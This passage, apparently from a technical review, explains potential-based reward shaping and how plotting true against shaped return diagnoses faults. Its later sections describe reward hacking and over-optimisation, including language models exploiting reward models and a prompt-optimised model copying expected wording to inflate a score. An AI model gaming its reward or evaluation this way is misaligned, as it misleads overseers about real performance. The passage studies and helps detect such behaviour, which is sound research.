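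In a failed proof, the method gives one fixed score to every step before the first error and another to every step from the error onwards, so the scores are not differences of this probability. Under true potential shaping, a valid step that brings the proof no closer to completion would earn roughly nothing, but here it gets the same score as a valid step that solves half the problem. The scores therefore don't telescope, and the potential is better understood as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee that it keeps the ranking of policies.

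The method slightly improved most of the reported results. With 64 attempts per problem, STP-Lean, one of the models Kim and Yun trained further, rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark but fell from 19.1% to 19.0% on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, it rose from 55.9% to 57.1% on MiniF2F and from 17.2% to 18.6% on ProofNet.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) depart furthest from the theorem in *PGPO* and explicitly make no claim of policy invariance. Their method runs several attempts at the same task and treats moments with identical observation text as the same state. A state's potential is the average return over all visits to it, across all attempts. An action gets credit if it leads to a state with a higher potential, even if its own attempt later fails. In one household task, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Two attempts fail, but opening the cabinet in one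 gets more credit than walking up to it again in the other.

The method adds the potential difference to the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces an action, rather than to the reward. Before adding it, the method compares the difference with those for other actions from the same state and divides by their standard deviation. With exact values, adding potential shaping to the reward would leave every advantage unchanged, since it lowers the values of all actions in a state equally. Zheng and colleagues instead use the difference to estimate how good the action was, which would be sensible if Φ were the exact value of each state under the current policy. With few attempts the estimate can be noisy, and states with identical text can differ in important ways, such as whether the agent has already heated the mug.

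With a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method completed 93.0% of household tasks of familiar kinds and 75.0% of tasks on a simulated shopping site, compared with 92.8% and 71.5% for the strongest competitor. It did worse on unfamiliar household tasks, completing 88.7% against 90.2%. Zheng and colleagues reduce the weight of the potential term on tasks where the model already succeeds often. When they kept the weight constant, success on familiar household tasks fell to 87.6%, below the 89.7% that the method achieved without the potential term.

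## What shaping does to the speed of learning

Potential shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can speed up training or slow it down. The ranking depends on exact expected returns, whereas an agent in training acts on rough estimates of them, and shaping changes those estimates from the first step. Bahrpeyma stresses that the invariance theorems are about safety and don't establish any benefit. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the theorems also don't show which potential to choose.

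### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and adds a fraction of δ to Q(s, a). Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives potential shaping and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives only the true reward but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates throughout training.

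To see why, suppose the second learner's estimates exceed the first's by Φ(s) in every state, as they do at the start. The second learner's error is then

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

where Q stands for the first learner's estimates. Collecting the potentials gives r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), which is the first learner's error with its shaping reward included. Both estimates change by the same amount, so the difference is still Φ(s) after the update.

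In the three-cell task, with potentials of 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B, the first move from A to B gives the shaped learner an error of 0.34. The other learner's error is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2, which is also 0.34. If each learner adds half of its error to its estimate, the shaped learner's estimate rises from 0 to 0.17 and the other learner's from 0.2 to 0.37.

The two learners also choose the same actions, provided their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, as when they take the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random moves. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the result to every learning rule or to neural networks. For a small table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values and leaving the reward unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that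 starting values are harder to set in a neural network, and that no choice of starting values can reproduce a potential that changes during training.

Actor-critic algorithms have a similar equivalence. They train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value V(s) of each state. The actor learns from the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that if the critic holds V − Φ under shaping, the potentials cancel:

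r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Shaping affects what the actor learns before the critic has adjusted to the potential, but not afterward. While the critic's estimates are all 0, a move from A to B produces an error of 0 without shaping and 0.34 with it, so only the shaped actor learns from the move. The equivalence is exact only if terminal states have a potential of 0, the program handles time limits correctly, and it doesn't rescale the rewards.

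Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons showing that starting values can matter a great deal in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. The time to the first success can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the estimates start too low, but grows only polynomially if they start too high and the environment is deterministic. An agent with low estimates tends to repeat the first action that turns out better than its estimate. When estimates start high, the estimate for each action the agent tries drops below those for the untried actions, so the agent tries them all.

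### The optimal value function as the potential

Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function V* as a potential, which gives each state the expected return of the best policy from there. In the three-cell task, V*(A) = 0.9 and V*(B) = 1:

| Move | True reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
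| Staying in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |

If the potential is V*, the optimal value function, every correct move earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward equal to the return the agent loses by making it once. An agent that considered only its next reward would then find the best policy. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong (2003), who similarly explain that shaping helps by reducing how far ahead the learner has to look. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so real potentials are approximations.

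Even shaping with V* doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used it to train a Q-learning agent in a 25 × 25 grid. When all the agent's estimates started at −1 or at 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to settle.

In the three-cell task, if the estimates start at −1 and the agent stays in A, the new target is −0.09 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.99. This is above −1, so staying looks better than the untried move to the right, and the agent stays again. If the estimates start at 1, the correct move has a target of 0.9 and looks worse than actions the agent hasn't tried. If they start at 0, the estimate for the correct move stays at 0, the same as for the untried actions.

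Starting the estimates at −0.01 works best here. Taking the correct move raises its estimate to about −0.009, above all the others, while making either mistake lowers the estimate for that mistake. Müller and Kudenko's best run used a similar value. They give it as 0.01, but their explanation requires a small negative number.

### Shifting and scaling the potential

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant k to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the reward for each move between such states by −(1 − γ)k. They choose k = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, where r is the true reward for an ordinary step and Q₀ is the starting value of the estimates.

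For the agent that started at −1 in the three-cell task, r is 0 and k is 1. Staying in A now earns −0.19 and has a target of −1.09, which is below the starting estimate, so the agent stops preferring it. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this agent behaves like an unshaped one whose estimates start at −1 + Φ + 1 = Φ, because the shift cancels the starting value of −1.

Terminal states keep a potential of 0, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. However, the reward for the last move of an episode is k lower, which can mislead a learner. For example, if every step has a reward of −1, γ = 0.95 and the estimates start at 0, then k = −20, and entering any terminal state adds 20 to the reward, whether or not that state is the goal.

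In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, when only the goal gave a reward, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting values. With a penalty of 1 per step, the matching shift was again the only one that helped. In some of the five runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

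In tests with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, the direction of the shift mattered more than its exact size. In MountainCar, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the potential was the car's speed, a shift that raised each reward by 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls, shaping helped if the shift lowered the rewards or left them unchanged, but raising them kept performance close to zero.

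Multiplying the potential can also slow learning. Suppose Φ(A) = 4.5 and Φ(B) = 5. Entering G then earns 1 − 5 = −4, while stepping back earns 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.95. An agent whose estimates start at 0 will try both and at first prefer stepping back. The true shaped values are −4 and −4.19, so entering G is still better, but the agent discovers this only after its estimates for A have fallen far enough. Müller and Kudenko advise keeping the potentials between 0 and the goal reward when only the goal gives a reward and the estimates start at 0.

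In a long corridor, a potential Φ that ranges from 0 to 1 differs little between neighbouring cells. If Φ rises evenly over 200 cells and γ = 0.99, a step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.00495 − 0.01Φ(s), which is negative beyond about the middle. From there on, correct moves look worse than untried ones. Müller and Kudenko avoid this with a potential that grows by a constant factor per cell. If the factor is greater than 1/γ, every step forward gives a positive shaping reward.

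### How much a good potential can save

Theorists usually measure learning speed by regret, the total expected return an agent loses during training by not following the best policy from the start. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper bound on the regret of an agent that has an approximation Ṽ of V* and a factor β such that V* never exceeds βṼ. The agent caps its value estimates at βṼ and uses Ṽ to set the size of its exploration bonuses, but it doesn't receive Ṽ as a shaping reward.

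The agent can discard an action if it would be worse than the best one even with the next state's value at its cap. In the three-cell task, let u be the cap for cell A. The agent can discard staying in A if 0.9u is below 0.9, and stepping back from B if 0.9u is below 1. The true value of A is 0.9, so a cap up to 11% too high rules out both actions, and one up to 23% too high still rules out stepping back.

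States that the agent can reach only through discarded actions can also be ignored. The main term of the limit then grows with the square root of the number of remaining states instead of all states. In simulations, the saving was large when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. It was smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Errors with β = 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but much larger errors slowed learning, especially in the corridors. In an open grid, the agent could go around a state with a misleading value.

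*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) comes closer to ordinary potential shaping. Its agent receives the potential differences as reward, though it also caps its estimates at Φ. The method requires Φ to be at least V* everywhere but no more than the largest possible return. For the actions that such a potential can rule out, the upper bound on regret grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth. With 100-step episodes, that part of the bound is 100 times smaller. The actual regret may fall by much less, because these are worst-case bounds.

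Li and colleagues also show how a potential learned from recordings can mislead an agent. In their grids, wind could blow the agent into lava. One demonstrator could see the wind and took a risky route only when the air was calm, but the recordings didn't include the wind. Potentials computed directly from these recordings slowed the learning of an agent that couldn't see the wind, because they made the risky route look valuable. When they instead calculated an upper limit on each state's value that allowed for the missing information, their agent found the safe route sooner.

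*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) studies deterministic tasks with T steps and A actions per step. At each step, its reference algorithm, GORP, tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. GORP takes T²Aᵏm environment steps in total, or T²Aᴴ with H = k + log_A m, and the smallest H that works is the effective horizon. If only one sequence of T actions gives a reward, H is about T, so the number of environment steps grows exponentially with T. If every correct action earns 1, H hardly grows with T.

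Exact potential shaping can't turn the first kind of task into the second, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe potential shaping as the usual way to do so. In the first task, a policy that makes one mistake ties with a policy that makes only mistakes, and potential shaping doesn't break ties. It wouldn't help GORP either, because GORP compares the returns of complete episodes, and if the potential is 0 at the end, shaping subtracts the same amount from all of them. The benefit has to come in algorithms that learn before the episode ends, such as Q-learning and actor-critic algorithms.

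They tested their measure on 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN, so neither measure was better for both algorithms. Measures that ignore the reward predict no change, and their median error was only a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. Shaping therefore changed training time by no more than these factors in at least half of the versions. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the shaping potentials measured distance as if there were no walls, which may explain the small effect.

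### Walls, lava and two measures of distance

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether walls matter by training PPO in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid environments. The agent has 324 steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid. A wall with a single gap blocks the way in one task, and a line of lava with a single gap blocks it in the other. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it.

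One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to be −1 at the start and 0 at the goal and in lava. The potential was not reset to 0 at the time limit, but discounting reduced its value there to about 4%. Another group received a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for increasing it.

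The experiment had 160 runs of 3 million steps, 10 for each combination of reward, task and view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered the main comparisons in advance. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, so faster learning means a higher score. The number of runs that never learned is in brackets:

| Reward | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
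|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Plain bonus | 0.00 (10) | not tested | 0.00 (10) | not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with no shaping. The evidence was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) but stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Most of the unshaped agents' late failures came from not finding the gap, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. In the wall task with the smaller view, it slowed learning from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002), although it preserves the ranking of policies almost exactly.

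These results come from two small tasks and one algorithm with default settings. Both potentials used the agent's true position, and the shortest-path potential also used the full map. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of extra information, which the designer could have given the critic directly. View size had no detectable effect on the benefit of shaping in the registered test, which measured how quickly successful agents reached the goal after crossing the line.

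The agents didn't learn in any of the 20 runs with the plain bonus. They went in circles in almost every episode because the bonus rewards cycles.

Potential shaping also caused more episodes to end in lava early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this because lava has a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Lava never becomes the better choice over a whole episode, but an agent early in training reacts to the immediate reward. An extra penalty in the potential of cells next to lava didn't help learning. The penalty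 also applied to the gap in the lava, which is the only way through.

The loops in the wall task are harder to explain. With the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs that used the shortest-path potential never learned and ran out of time in almost every episode. All 10 unshaped runs learned, though the difference in average scores could be due to chance (p = 0.22). One possible cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 outside terminal states, which turned that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 new runs still never learned.

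They suggest two other causes but tested neither. The software rescaled the rewards, which changes how much weight shaping has during training. The critic may also have been unable to learn V − Φ, because the potential Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, and two positions can look the same in the agent's 5 × 5 view.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that the method by Adamczyk and colleagues, which uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential, helped learning in some environments and hurt it in others. In *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, an automatically generated potential made learning slightly less stable in one gridworld and led to a suboptimal policy. With a second algorithm, the agent became so cautious that it earned no reward.

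## Plotting true return against shaped return

A low success rate, like that of some agents in the MiniGrid experiments, doesn't show whether the reward or the learning algorithm is responsible. A designer who can compute the true return can often find out by comparing it with the shaped return for the same policies. Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers report both returns, though only three of the eight shaped driving papers discussed earlier reported any return.

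### The procedure

1. Write the true reward and the shaping reward as two separate functions, and store both values for every transition.
2. Train on their sum. Keep the true return out of everything that affects training, including the choice of learning rate and the decision when to stop.
3. At regular intervals, freeze the policy and run it for a fixed number of evaluation episodes, with the same starting states each time.
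4. Compute both returns for each of these episodes, using the learner's discount factor and the rewards as they were before the software rescaled or capped them.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. Draw both returns against training steps, with a separate pair of curves for each seed. Then draw a scatter plot with one point per checkpoint or policy, with the true return on the horizontal axis and the shaped return on the vertical axis.

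The number of evaluation episodes needed depends on how much the returns vary. Wandering's true return in the three-cell task has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the mean of 100 episodes is typically within 0.02 of the expected value. That is enough to distinguish Wandering from Direct, whose true return is 0.144 higher.

Averaging over seeds can hide failed runs. In the wall task with the smaller view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the shortest-path potential ten times. Seven runs reached success rates of 0.94 to 1.00 and three never learned, so no run was close to the mean of 0.68.

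The designer also has to decide how the agent picks actions during evaluation. In the lava task with the larger view, unshaped agents ran out of time in 22% of episodes when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, and in 38% when they always took the most probable action. The two methods give different policies, so each needs its own point on the plot.

### Four policies on one plot

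The table gives the coordinates of the four example policies under the plain bonus of 0.5 and under potential shaping with potentials of 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B. The rows are in order of shaped return under the bonus.

| Policy | True return | Shaped return, bonus of 0.5 | Shaped return, potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Direct | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| Wandering | 0.76 | 1.97 | 0.56 |
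| Looping | 0 | 2.63 | −0.20 |

Under potential shaping, the points lie on a line with slope 1 that crosses the vertical axis at −0.2. Under the bonus, the leftmost policy is also the highest.

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of policy pairs that the two returns rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With the bonus of 0.5, both returns rank Direct and Wandering above Hesitant, but they rank the other four pairs in opposite orders, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. With a bonus of 0.1, only Hesitant and Looping swap places, and tau is 2/3. Potential shaping keeps every pair in the same order, so tau is 1.

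Any order-preserving change puts the policies on a rising straight line, as the earlier relation J₂ = aJ₁ + b implies. The slope is 1 if the designer hasn't rescaled the reward. Each point has to be an average over episodes, because redistribution can scatter the returns of single episodes.

### Reading the curves

Under exact potential shaping, the gap between the two curves should be constant, which gives the designer a way to test the program. In every episode that ends in a terminal state, the shaped return minus the true return should equal −Φ(first state), which is −0.2 in the three-cell task whatever the agent does. If a completed episode gives any other number, the designer should look for a missing γ or a terminal state with a nonzero potential.

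When an agent over-optimises the shaped reward, the shaped and true returns rise together and then diverge, as they do in the table. From top to bottom, the shaped return under the bonus rises at every row, while the true return climbs from 0.31 to 0.90 and then drops to 0.76 and finally 0. An agent would produce these curves if it started out hesitant, learned to go straight to G and then discovered the rewarded lap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar course for language models. Early in training, high scores go with real quality, but the model later produces unfamiliar outputs on which the score is unreliable.

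A widening gap alone is not over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a training reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for high scores then also selects for lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

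points of true reward. With equal variances, the true reward rises half as fast as the score, so the gap grows steadily, but the true reward never falls.

If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat, there are two common explanations. The agent may be collecting shaping reward in a way unrelated to the task, or it may be making real progress towards a sparse reward it hasn't reached yet, as when it is halfway down a long corridor. The designer can watch some episodes to find out which. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an example of the first from Wahi's work on optimising prompts, where one change to a prompt raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's explanations matched the expected ones. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

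When both returns stay low, the agent has learned little, and the plot gives almost no evidence of whether the reward is sound. Even a reward that ranks every policy correctly can produce this pattern. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that errors that preserve the policy ordering can still slow training. If a reward hardly varies between the outputs the model currently produces, algorithms that adjust the policy in small steps have almost no gradient to follow.

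The curve of true return can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's outputs. In that analysis, the true reward declines from the start under some conditions, and declines and then improves under others. When the decline is followed by improvement, a designer who stops at the first fall in true return stops too early.

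### Comparing the learner with a reference policy

A reference policy helps find the cause of a bad result. It can be a hand-written controller, a human expert or an earlier checkpoint, as long as the designer can compute its true and shaped returns on the same task.

Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the reference is Direct, with a true return of 0.90 and a shaped return of 1.85. If training ends with Looping, Direct has the higher true return but the lower shaped return. The shaped reward is at fault because it ranks Looping above Direct, so a better algorithm would not help. If training ends with Hesitant, Direct is higher on both returns. The shaped reward favours the better policy, but the algorithm failed to find it.

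The reward may still be flawed after the second result. With a better algorithm, the agent can go from Hesitant to Direct and then on to Looping, so the designer has to repeat the comparison after improving the algorithm. The comparison also needs a good reference. Wandering beats Hesitant on both returns, so a designer who used Hesitant as the reference would find nothing wrong with a learner that had already begun to turn back from the goal.

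Under exact potential shaping, the reference can't have both a higher expected true return and a lower expected shaped return than the learner. If the measurements show this and sampling error can't explain it, the program is computing the shaping incorrectly.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, separate the causes of poor play in a similar way. Their agents played video games without seeing the score and learned instead from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two short clips an annotator would prefer. When a program based on the game's score did the annotating, an agent could play poorly because the model had failed to fit the preferences or because the agent had failed to maximise the model's reward. Human annotators added two more possible causes, since they could make mistakes or want something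 other than a high score. By plotting the learned reward against the true one, Ibarz and colleagues could rule out a failure to fit the preferences in most games.

### A false alarm in undiscounted logs

Training software often logs the plain sum of an episode's rewards. For potential shaping this sum contains an extra term, which appears when the shaping reward is split in two:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

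Over an episode of T moves, the parts in brackets telescope even without discounting. The undiscounted sum is therefore

Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)].

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, every state before the goal adds a positive amount to the last part. Longer episodes then have larger totals, although the discounted sum is the same as before.

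In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, γ was 0.99 and the potential was −1 at the start. An agent that stayed at its starting distance for all 324 steps would add 3.24 to the log in this way, while a successful 20-step episode would add about 0.1. In the three shortest-path runs that never learned, undiscounted totals were 2.51 to 2.77 for episodes that ran out of time and 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. Someone reading this log would conclude that the shaping rewarded the agent for running out of time.

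With discounting, the order reverses and successes score higher than timeouts. The shaping rewards of a timed-out episode sum to about 0.97. Those of a 20-step success sum to 1, and the discounted true reward adds another 0.78. The shifted potential from the previous section didn't stop the loops, but it also reversed the order in the undiscounted log. In the runs that learned, shaping with this potential added −0.61 to −0.85 to timeouts and −0.10 to −0.16 to successes.

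Undiscounted logs also make it harder to recognise a real fault. Stepping back and forth between two cells forever has a discounted value of about 2.0 under the plain bonus, whereas potential shaping gives no behaviour an advantage over another. In undiscounted logs, the two look like a severe and a mild case of the same problem, because timed-out episodes collected 11.0 to 11.5 in shaping reward under the bonus and 2.05 to 2.50 under the straight-line potential. A designer who cares about the undiscounted true return can plot it as a third curve, but should use discounted returns to compare the two rewards.

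### When a clean plot misleads

A plot shows only the policies included in it. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and an agent in the three-cell task starts with Hesitant and gradually learns to leave A sooner, while always moving right in B. Every policy along the way has a shaped return 2.06 times its true return. The checkpoints therefore lie on a straight line and tau is 1, as if the designer had only rescaled the reward. Yet Looping is the best policy under the shaped reward, and it is missing from the plot because the agent hasn't yet tried moving left.

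The designer can reduce this risk by adding policies that training didn't produce. Random policies and agents from earlier projects are easy to add, and a policy that deliberately repeats any cycle that seems to gain reward takes only a few lines of code. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards implies that nearly every change to a reward reverses the order of some pair of policies, so adding policies can expose a fault but can't rule one out.

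The true return also becomes less trustworthy once the designer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the evaluation measures each one with a standard error of 0.05. The checkpoint with the highest measured true return will on average appear 0.09 better than it is, by chance. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes this bias. New episodes don't help if the "true" reward is itself imperfect, because repeated selection then favours policies that exploit its flaws, even though the agent never trained on it.

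### Early curves from Atari and language models

The experiments that made these plots standard used a proxy reward, which replaces the true reward instead of adding to it. The same reasoning applies because the difference between the proxy and the true reward acts as the shaping reward.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, normally updating the reward model with new comparisons throughout training. In a separate test, they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. The predicted reward and the game score rose together or stayed close at first, then the predicted reward climbed while the score fell sharply. The published curves show only one seed per game. With continued feedback, they saw only temporary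 drops in score, because annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common.

Their scatter plots show that agreement can depend on how long the stretch of play is. In Q\*bert, a game about colouring tiles, the reward model trained on human preferences didn't reliably distinguish covering one tile from covering two within 25 steps, but over 1,000 steps its totals agreed well with the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human-trained model failed, partly because the annotator penalised deaths that don't lower the game's score.

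In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022), four of the five proxies that lowered the true reward did so through a sudden change in behaviour as the agents became more capable. A plot for a small agent may therefore show true and shaped return rising steadily together, even if true return would drop for a larger agent trained on the same reward.

Gao and colleagues measured the shape of the curve for language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks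 the one it scores highest.

They plotted both scores against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that value, or four times the divergence. The second returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction with n up to 60,000.

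Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

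They also found that divergence is a poor horizontal axis for comparing algorithms, because reinforcement learning required much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar change in score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

The curve also appears in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The vertical axis showed how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answer. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

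### Correlation before and after optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, called the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

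The condition for reward hacking is harder to meet than the one for over-optimisation. If an agent starts with Hesitant, improves to Direct and then declines to Wandering, its true return falls from 0.90 to 0.76. That is over-optimisation, but the return is still well above Hesitant's 0.31. The agent would meet the condition for reward hacking only if it came close to Looping.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was based on total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but the trained cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In a pandemic management setting, the proxy left out political costs. In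 a small gridworld, the proxy rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, which made all its tomato plants appear watered. In a language model setting, the true reward was a larger reward model and the proxy was a smaller one.

In all five, scatter plots of single states and actions showed a positive correlation under the base policy, which broke down after optimisation. The table gives median true returns over five seeds:

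| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty in the fourth column grows as the new policy's visit counts move away from those of the base policy. It uses the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the ratio of new to base visit counts, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. This divergence rises sharply when the new policy does more of something the base policy rarely did. If the new policy spends half its time on something the base policy did 1% of the time, the chi-squared divergence is about 24, while the KL divergence is 1.6.

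Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true return over the base policy is at least

(1/r) × (gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where r is the correlation under the base policy and both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4 the limit is −0.25, so a loss is possible. A positive limit is useful because the designer doesn't need to measure the new policy's true return to compute it, but she does need a reliable value for r.

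Penalising visit counts often worked better than penalising changes in action probabilities, which is the usual method for language models. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The results with the penalty are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty weight that gave the best true return in each setting. A designer who couldn't compute that return would have to choose the weight another way. In the gridworld, the agents trained on the true reward did worse than the penalised agents, so by the reference-policy test they were weakly optimised. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the language model on the "true" reward, because they found that with enough optimisation an agent could exploit it too.

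### Newer measurements

Even when two rewards agree closely overall, performance may collapse if the errors are at the top of the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates the effect of reversing the order of only the best or only the worst answers. Reversing the top 10% changes the order of 1 pair in 100, so tau is still 0.98. With errors at the top, performance looked acceptable while the model stayed close to its starting point, but its win rate collapsed as the KL divergence from that point grew. The paper concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors about the best answers. A designer reading the scatter plot should therefore look closely at the policies with the highest shaped returns and not rely on a single correlation.

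Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak of the true curve depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a simple formula. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

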